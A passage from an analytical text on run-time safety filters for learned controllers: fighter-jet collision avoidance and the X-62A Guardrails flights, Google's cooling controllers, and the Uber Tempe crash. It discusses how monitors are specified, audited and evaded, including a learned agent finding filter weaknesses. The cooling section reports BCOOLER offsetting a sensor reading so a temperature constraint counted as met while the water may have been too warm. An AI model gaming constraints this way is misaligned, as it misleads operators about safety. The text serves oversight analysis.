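*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

The car in the example is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, so the filter has to act at the edge of the safe set. The safe set corresponds to the winning region of a shield computed from temporal logic, except that here the motion is continuous.

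A safe set is specific to a particular controller and machine. If the brakes wear until *a* falls by half, the car needs twice the distance to stop, and some states that used to be safe no longer are. The rule about the wall and the constraint set stay the same, so someone who reviews only the written rule would miss the change that made the filter unsafe.

There are two ways to find out whether a state is safe. The *explicit* way is to work out the whole safe set in advance, as the formula does for the car. This is quick to check in use but often impossible to compute for a complicated machine. The *implicit* way is to simulate the backup controller while the machine is running:

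1. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed input would lead to.
2. From there, it simulates the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time.
3. It passes the proposed input if the simulated path stays in the constraint set and ends in a *backup set*, a small region already known to be safe. If not, the backup controller takes over.

For a car, the backup set might contain every state in which it is stopped clear of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly indefinitely. The simulation only needs to reach the backup set to show that the aircraft can stay safe from then on.

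The implicit method's weakness is that it relies on prediction. The longer the backup manoeuvre takes, the further the real aircraft may depart from the simulated one. The monitor also checks the path only at separate moments, so in principle the aircraft could break a limit between checks. Designers deal with this by adding a margin or checking more often.

### The automatic ground-collision system

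In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, twice ordered him by radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on these jets for less than two years, took control as the instructor shouted a third time. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

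Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of run-time assurance, although a human is the primary controller. Auto GCAS uses the implicit method. Its monitor keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre.

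Handing control to the pilot would not have helped here, because he was unconscious. The X-62A's safety trips, by contrast, hand control to a pilot, so they work only if that pilot is alert. This is easier to ensure in a test cockpit than on a public road.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. For example, if the navigation system gives the wrong orientation, an automatic recovery might pull the aircraft into the ground. Each exception is sensible but leaves the aircraft unprotected, so a guarantee from Auto GCAS is incomplete unless it lists them all.

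The order of priorities also reflects how pilots respond to false blocks. One pilot said during development that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out what counted as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not unnecessary if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare before the aircraft would scrape the ground, because an attentive pilot would already have acted.

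Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust, and a filter that pilots trust is more likely to be on when they need it. But pilots can then change the protection without anyone else's approval. Under the requirements, the system must record data about every automatic recovery. An investigator would also want to know which mode the pilot had selected and how long the system had been off, because records of recoveries alone don't show when protection was reduced or missing.

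### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS takes over completely or does nothing. That suits an emergency, but it would be a nuisance to a pilot or an AI agent that has good reason to fly near a limit for several minutes. A *control barrier function* lets a filter intervene gradually.

The function, *h*(*x*), measures how far inside the safe set the system is. It is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter allows *h* to fall, but it limits how fast:

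d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go any further.

For the car, *h* = 2*ad* − *v*². If *u* is the car's acceleration towards the wall, the condition works out as

*u* ≤ α(*h*)/(2*v*) − *a*.

Far from the wall, α(*h*) is large and the driver can accelerate. As *h* shrinks, the filter first limits acceleration and then requires gentle braking. At the edge, α(*h*) is zero, so *u* can be at most −*a*, which means full braking. The filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the permitted input closest to the one proposed.

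Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a variant called Guardrails on the X-62A. The standard method would have required them to calculate how small changes in the aircraft's state affect its whole predicted recovery, which becomes expensive for a model as large as theirs. Guardrails avoids that calculation by blending two inputs. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees, and takes *h* to be the smallest safety margin along the way, including a check that the aircraft completes the turn. The input sent to the aircraft is then

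*u*<sub>act</sub> = (1 − λ)*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + λ*u*<sub>backup</sub>, with λ = e<sup>−β max(0, *h*)</sup>.

The blending parameter λ rises from near 0 well inside the safe set, where the pilot flies the aircraft, to 1 at the edge, where the backup controller does. With a smaller constant β, the backup controller begins to influence the flight further from the edge.

### The Guardrails flights

The team tested fourteen scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, nobody had previously flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew each scenario and was told to try to break the limits.

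In one test the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never quite reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When he turned away from a limit, λ quickly fell and he could fly freely again. In another test he flew straight at a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary. The pilot tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but λ stayed near 1 and the aircraft held its course.

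The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a limit on g-force. In one of them, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it from crossing the boundary, then returned control when the pilot flew away from it. The pilot rolled the other way and flew at the boundary again with the nose down. When he pulled back hard at the floor, Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the command at 4 g. Another test lasted ten minutes and included several such attempts.

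Singletary and colleagues report success on all fourteen scenarios and describe every limit as satisfied. This is true of the altitude and geofence results they show, but only partly true of g-force. Guardrails kept the *commanded* load between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went past these limits by fractions of a g, though the pilot had asked to go much further past them. A limit on what the pilot's body experiences applies to the measured load, so these overshoots were missed violations by the report's definition.

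The flights do not show how the filter would perform with a learned agent. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for both human and AI pilots, and the mathematics is the same for both. However, their proof assumes that the proposed input does not jump when the aircraft's state changes by a tiny amount. Many neural networks meet this condition, but an agent that chooses between a few distinct manoeuvres might not.

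A test pilot who is trying to break the limits is arguably a harder test of the filter than an agent that is trying to win a dogfight. But an agent that trains behind the filter for millions of simulated flights could find weaknesses that no pilot would find in five flights. Repeating the fourteen scenarios with an agent in control would settle this, and the X-62A is equipped to do it. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns this research into products, which is another reason for someone else to run the tests.

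### What a reviewer can check

Flight filters are easier to review than most because their rules concern a few physical quantities. The model behind Guardrails describes the aircraft with eight numbers: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor. The margin for the altitude rule is the altitude minus 18,700 feet, and it must not be negative. When several rules apply, the filter uses whichever has the smallest margin. Engineers can measure an altimeter's error, and they don't need a fallible judge to decide what "altitude" means, as they would for "personal information" in an email.

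Reviewers can also test the physical model against real flights. The published plots show the load that the pilot requested, the load that Guardrails commanded and the load that the aircraft experienced. The experienced load visibly departed from the commanded load, which the paper attributes to an oversimplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. Outsiders would have no comparable way to find a wrong assumption in many other filters.

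The plots also include λ, which must be logged for a blended filter. Auditors can count safety trips because each happens at a definite moment. With blending, λ rises gradually and both controllers contribute to the aircraft's motion, so to count interventions auditors would have to choose a value of λ at which one begins, and two auditors could choose differently. A full record of both inputs and λ would at least let them establish how much of any movement came from the pilot.

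Verifying the filter separately is a considerable advantage in a programme that changed 100,000 lines of software in 21 flights. Engineers can also divide the filter into components, each with a guarantee about its output that holds under stated assumptions about its input. In a ground-collision system, the navigation unit might be guaranteed to give a position accurate to within some distance. Given that accuracy, the monitor is guaranteed to warn in time, and given a timely warning, the backup controller is guaranteed to keep the aircraft clear of the ground. If an accident happens anyway, investigators can look for the first guarantee that failed to identify the team responsible for that component.

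This works only if the reviewer has the real components. Singletary and colleagues leave out the exact backup controller that flew on the X-62A and print one that "could achieve a similar result", so readers can check the theory but not the code. Hobbs and colleagues point out that one can verify either an algorithm or the software that implements it. A proof about the algorithm does not rule out a programming error in the software.

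Run-time assurance now has a published standard, ASTM F3269, from ASTM International. It covers unmanned aircraft with complex functions that engineers cannot verify by the usual methods. Monitors and recovery controllers limit what those functions can do. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition builds on the design that switches between a primary and a backup controller, and the second allows for other kinds of filter. The standard also discusses several recovery controllers working side by side, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

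Such controllers can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, avoiding the ground may carry it over the geofence. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the aircraft may then break the other limit. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to build. The first design requires somebody to rank the limits in advance. A reviewer should ask to see that ranking and find out who approved it, because it determines which limit the filter will break when they conflict.

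### Model error and other limits

Regulators require that any failure that would break a strict safety constraint on a commercial aircraft occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A programme of 21 flights, or even 21,000, could not demonstrate that rate directly. Most of the case for a filter must therefore come from analysis, which is no more reliable than the model it uses.

Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes that the aircraft always points in the direction it is moving. Singletary and colleagues defend this simple model by citing drones and walking robots that stayed safe with even simpler ones. The altitude and geofence tests support them, but the g-force overshoots show that a model adequate for some limits can be too simple for others.

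They also suggest that future work add limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air, because the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and none of its rules covered it, so a dangerous loss of speed did not violate the specification. A safety pilot or the older safety trips could protect against this danger, which the designers of the new filter had left out.

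The team also acknowledges that Guardrails began to act farther above the altitude floor than necessary. When the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between him and the backup controller. Giving the backup controller more authority would have reduced the motion, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

Engineers can allow for some model error. Hobbs and colleagues add a disturbance to the model, such as wind up to a certain strength, and require the filter to keep the system safe for every disturbance within that bound. The filter then intervenes earlier because it has to account for the worst gust. The guarantee still fails if the real wind exceeds the bound, but a reviewer can compare the stated bound with weather records.

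Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller would do the job, when engineers can fully verify the primary controller, or when nothing serious depends on the system. A filter adds cost, more parts that can fail and another target for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using a filter in place of some confidence in the primary controller. A developer who relies on the filter to catch everything has only one layer of protection, which depends on a model that is never exactly right.

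## Operator-written limits on Google's learned cooling controllers

A constraint filter has more time to act in a cooling plant than in an aircraft, because water and air warm over minutes. The conventional controls that used to run the plant can also take over again. Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. The operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. DeepMind (2016) reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent.

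The operators found this way of working too laborious, and in August 2018 the company announced a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how candidate actions would affect energy use and temperature.
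3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints that the operators have defined. It picks the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The local control system at the data centre checks that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

The confidence test is learned, so only the two constraint checks are hand-coded filters. There are also other safeguards. If the controller violates a constraint anyway, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can switch from AI control back to the conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

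### What a second check adds

The local check helps when the cloud software fails. A bug might skip the first check, the cloud's list of constraints might be out of date, or an instruction might arrive garbled. The local system can still refuse the instruction because its check does not depend on the cloud software working correctly.

How much the second check helps depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses one bad instruction in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, only one bad instruction in ten thousand will get past both. But if both rely on a temperature sensor that reads two degrees low, they will miss the same instructions, and the second check will add almost nothing. The same is true if both lists omit the same hazard or contain the same mistaken limit. Gamble and Gao do not explain how much the lists overlap or who writes the local one.

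The number of local rejections would be useful to know, because each is an instruction that the first check let through. If there were none for a long time, the first check could be working well or the second could merely be repeating it. A reviewer would need both lists to tell which.

### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

Google's announcement includes neither list, but a later paper shows what such constraints look like. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe live trials of a controller called BCOOLER, whose core algorithm they call similar to the one in Google's data centres. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, at a university campus and at a site combining a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

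BCOOLER controlled the plant that chills water to cool the buildings' air. Every five minutes it chose twelve settings, such as the target temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on these settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

A constraint on an action can be as simple as *a*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 42, where *a*<sub>1</sub> is a chiller's target temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Code can check this by comparing two numbers, without a forecast. BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step, all of which satisfied every action constraint, so it could not recommend a forbidden setting.

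A constraint on an outcome might be max(θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ 45, where each θ is a future reading of a water-temperature sensor. Those readings also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. BCOOLER therefore used ten neural networks to predict the highest reading over the next 15 minutes for each candidate. If μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and *u* the limit, a candidate passed when

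μ + σ ≤ *u*.

With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, a candidate passes if σ is 0.5 but fails if σ is 1. The filter is therefore more cautious when the networks disagree more. However, σ does not measure how wrong the networks are, because ten networks trained on the same records can agree and all be mistaken.

Luo and colleagues state that the outcome constraints hold only if the predictions are correct, and the managers tolerated small violations. BCOOLER's 59 action constraints stayed the same when the team retrained the policy, which is a common argument for using filters. For the 24 outcome constraints, the written limit could stay at 45 while the test of whether an action met it changed, because the team retrained the networks every day. The same networks also predicted energy use, so this part of the filter was not really outside the learned policy.

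Looking 15 minutes ahead also did not establish that the plant was in a safe set, from which it could obey its limits indefinitely. The chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so turning one off was safe only if the others could cope for that long. The team wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run, replacing that part of the learned policy instead of checking its output.

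*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes another Google controller, which ran the fans and water valves on a server floor. Hard limits applied only to its actions. Each fan speed and valve opening had to stay within a fixed range and could change only by a limited amount every 30 seconds. The outcomes, temperature and air pressure, had targets instead. The controller balanced the cost of power and water against a penalty that grew with the square of the distance from each target. With the best of three models, temperature and pressure both stayed close to their targets in about 86 percent of the data.

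This design provides weaker assurance about temperature, but nobody could mistake the target for a guarantee. It still depends on what the sensors measure. Lazic and colleagues used the median of each local group of sensors so that one broken sensor would not distort the controller's input, but a median can also hide a real hot spot that only one sensor detects.

There is some evidence that correcting a controller's actions works better than relying on penalties alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a controller that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It had far fewer temperature violations than one trained with penalties in its reward. Since the first controller was also trained differently, the correction may not explain the whole difference.

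### Bad predictions and bad sensors

BCOOLER's early networks learned from records of the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and kept many settings constant. As a result, the networks could predict those records well while ignoring the settings, a fault that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal.

If the predicted temperature does not depend on the proposed action, an outcome filter cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones and must either pass them all or reject them all. Luo and colleagues found this problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own control, though they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller. Tests of this kind became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new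 model.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing cooling policies in a *digital twin*, a simulation of the data centre, before using them in the real one. This could expose dangerous behaviour without overheating any servers. A twin built from separate evidence would also be less likely to share the networks' mistakes, but its results would still be predictions.

Some sensors gave no data, stuck at one value or jumped suddenly, and some used different units from the constants in the constraints. For example, if whoever wrote a rule meant a maximum of 45°F but the sensor reported Celsius, the code would allow water at 10°C, which is 50°F.

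BCOOLER also learned to compensate for sensors that disagreed. In one case the water had to be no warmer than 45°F at the main supply sensor, and a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main one. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor then read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, but if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was two degrees too warm while the constraint still counted as satisfied.

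Such a correction also goes out of date when a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor. A setting of 47 would then produce water at 47 until the networks adjusted. A fixed cap on the chiller setting would prevent this, but it would also block the useful correction.

### How the constraints changed during the trials

The facility managers drew up the constraints for BCOOLER with Trane and the researchers, and people had to improve these rules during the building trials. When Google announced its 2018 controller, one of its operators had remarked, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." The facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether it was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance.

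The result was not always easy to read. One constraint had the form

*t*<sub>1</sub> ≤ min(*h*<sub>3</sub>, 3 + max(*h*<sub>1</sub>, min(*l*<sub>1</sub>, *l*<sub>1</sub> + (*o*<sub>1</sub> − *l*<sub>2</sub>)(*h*<sub>1</sub> − *l*<sub>1</sub>)/(*h*<sub>2</sub> − *l*<sub>2</sub>)))).

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> is a temperature, and the other six symbols are a mix of sensor readings and values that the facility manager chose and could later change. The permitted temperature can therefore change while the formula stays the same. A reviewer would need all six values from the moment BCOOLER rejected an action to reconstruct why it did so.

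Some constraints conflicted, and at times no action satisfied all of them. BCOOLER then handed control back to the conventional rule-based controller while the team identified the conflicting constraints. The team also compared BCOOLER's decisions with the conventional controller's. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if a constraint had not forbidden it. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

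These methods are good at finding rules that are too strict but much worse at finding missing ones, because an action that no constraint forbids produces neither an empty list nor a complaint about lost savings. In the trials, Trane or the researchers could also catch such actions by switching BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. It would also switch off automatically after violating a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. In each case a Trane operator had to turn it back on by hand, so the shutoff was latched, like the X-62A's safety trips.

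Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER satisfied the outcome constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. This suggests that switching to BCOOLER did not make violations much more common, but it also means that the conventional controller, which served as the backup, broke some of the limits it was supposed to restore. Some limits were so tight that both controllers violated them until the team made corrections. An average over the whole trial is hard to interpret without knowing which limits applied on which days.

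### Energy savings

The figures for Google's own data centres are historical and self-reported. Gamble and Gao report a 12 percent improvement over performance before AI control when autonomous control began, and about 30 percent nine months later, measured as the energy needed for each unit of cooling. They do not explain how they allowed for other changes over that period.

The building trials had a better design. At each site, BCOOLER and the conventional controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and excluded the first two hours after each switch. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. Trane had tuned the conventional controller before the comparison, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger.

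The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the trials as two field experiments rather than as evidence of lasting, widespread use.

### Rules written by the people who run the plant

It makes sense to let operators write the constraints because they know the equipment, they deal with the consequences when servers overheat, and at Google they could also exit AI control without waiting for the developers.

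But the operators' employer also benefits from loosening the rules. A strict constraint visibly raises energy use every day, whereas a missing one may do no harm until something overheats. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the controller's operating range as the technology matured, but do not say who would have to approve this or on what evidence. The general procedures for such changes matter more when the same organisation writes the rules, pays the electricity bill and judges the results.

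Outsiders cannot check how Google handled this. The announcement includes a graph of energy performance but no list of constraints, and no count of local rejections, automatic failovers or times operators took back control. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and Deepmind Take 2 AI to Control Googles Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted the same month that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The type of controller is also uncertain. The economics survey does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, although the algorithm used in the building trials strongly suggests that it is.

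The trials are better documented, but more parties shared responsibility. Facility managers supplied the limits, researchers encoded them, and Trane helped to relax them and controlled the switch. Luo and colleagues do not say when the limits were changed or who approved each change. If the clinic had become too warm after a constraint was relaxed, its patients could not have learned from the paper who made that decision.

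Interventions are also awkward to log under BCOOLER's method, because it discards thousands of candidate actions at every step and a count of them would mean almost nothing. A more useful record would contain the rejected action with the lowest predicted energy use and the constraint that excluded it. Reviewers could then see how much predicted energy savings each constraint ruled out and which constraints the operators had most reason to loosen.

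Later public accounts add little about the filter. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still describes the 40 percent figure from 2016 as the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that reported savings are not always comparable. Google's current data-centre page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports that in 2025 the company's data centres used 9 percent as much energy for cooling and other overheads as for computing. That figure combines the effects of building design, equipment and control software. The page does not mention the learned controller, so it does not show whether the 2018 system is still running or what limits it now has.

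## The 2018 Tempe crash and published driving rules

When Google's cooling software has no permitted action, conventional controls can take over while the water slowly warms. A car moving at 44 mph doesn't allow that much time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but a hand-coded rule held back hard braking for one of the last 1.2 seconds.

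The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own driving system. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

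### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from the usual goal for that class and the object's recorded positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane.

Three features of this design mattered in Tempe. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing from the person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

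| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
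| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible and the one-second suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
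| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the earlier positions that would have shown she was moving sideways. The car slowed a little before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

### Action suppression

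Uber called the one-second rule *action suppression*. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, gives its thresholds. The software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take control during that second.

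If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because the system, still in development, sometimes detected hazards that did not exist. Braking hard and suddenly on a public road is itself dangerous. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms, but they make the concern easy to understand.

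Emergency braking is a kind of filter, since it overrides the software's planned motion. Stopping for a hazard that isn't there is a false block. Uber dealt with its false blocks by adding a second rule that delayed both true and false alarms.

The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system also worried about false alarms. They made the system wait until an attentive pilot would already have acted, but it still starts its recovery while there is room to complete it. Uber's pause began only when avoiding a collision already required more braking than the software was allowed to use. Waiting could help if the hazard turned out to be false, if it moved away or if the operator stepped in. If the hazard was real and stayed where it was, the pause left even less time to brake.

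The pause was only part of the problem. If Uber had removed it and changed nothing else, the software still would not have braked hard, because at 1.2 seconds it could no longer prevent the collision within its limits. Instead, it would have sounded the alarm and begun the gradual slowdown one second earlier.

The limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within both limits for that time would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These figures assume that the brakes responded instantly.

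Action suppression blocked what its designers had told it to block, so the fault was in the specification. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system still under development. It objects to combining that suppression with a design that ruled out braking to reduce the severity of a crash, which left the operator as the main protection. She received no signal when the suppression began, and the first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

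### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and bicyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

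Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In many cases it did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

This evidence favours Volvo, which ran the simulation and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 or 44 mph, and the system's pedestrian protection has a 43 mph limit. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy and a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

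When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's system stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, and the companies had agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. The second filter had been switched off because of two real technical problems, but the companies solved both within nine months.

### Learned parts, coded parts and gaps in the record

The NTSB mentions machine learning only as something that developers of automated driving generally rely on, and does not identify which of Uber's components were learned. The record therefore does not support describing Tempe as a case where a learned policy detected the hazard and a coded rule ignored it.

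The software that classified objects from lidar and camera data was probably learned, as such software usually is. The one-second pause and the two braking limits were explicit rules. Discarding earlier positions and assigning no goal to jaywalkers also look like choices that engineers wrote down, though the reports describe them only as design features. How the software chose among several predicted paths remains unclear.

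If this reading is right, hand-written rules failed at two points. Some kept the software from predicting that the woman would cross, and others delayed and limited the braking once the software had determined that she was in the car's path. Neither retraining the classifier nor reviewing the emergency rule would have fixed both failures on its own.

Investigators could still reconstruct events to a tenth of a second because Uber had recorded what the sensors detected, each classification and predicted path, and the planned actions. Uber gave them the complete dataset and a playback. Because Volvo's safety module was switched off, it had recorded nothing about its own warnings or braking, so the evidence about this filter had to come from simulations and tests.

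### The Board's findings on supervision

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

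The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators to expect these pedestrians but didn't design the software to account for them, and it had no adequate safeguard to compensate.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made note-taking easier, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which also let it run more cars. That operator had more to do and no colleague in the car to notice if she stopped watching the road.

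People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves, according to research the NTSB cites. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a performance award a few months earlier, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

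Uber's self-driving division also had nobody whose main job was to question the braking rule. It had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, covered that role.

Arizona did little to oversee testing. It required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, so Uber never had to show the state its plan for emergencies. The NTSB listed the state's limited oversight as a contributing factor, along with the woman's decision to cross there. Her crossing broke state law, and drugs may have influenced her decision.

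### What Uber changed

Uber shortened the suppression period in steps, watching for side effects, and then removed it. The software now braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road, wherever the pedestrian was.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the new tests were run at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at 45 mph has to judge hazards from further away, where false alarms may be harder to avoid.

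After the crash, Uber made several changes that required no new knowledge about machine learning. It put a second person back in each car, and a camera now sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department under someone with long experience in the field and gave every employee a way to ask for testing to stop.

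### The legal outcome and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB resembles a forum in Bovens's sense because it can investigate and publish a judgement. However, it does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It recommended that Arizona and the federal government require safety plans from companies testing automated cars, but it could not compel either to do so.

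Uber reached a private settlement with members of the woman's family within weeks. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone* in her 2019 article of that name. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

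Some of the facts fit well. The operator did not write the braking rule, switch off Volvo's system or decide that one person was enough. Uber's design relied on her once its software had stopped trying to prevent the collision, but it did not warn her when that happened. She disengaged the automation by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so a log showing only who had control when the car struck the woman would list the operator.

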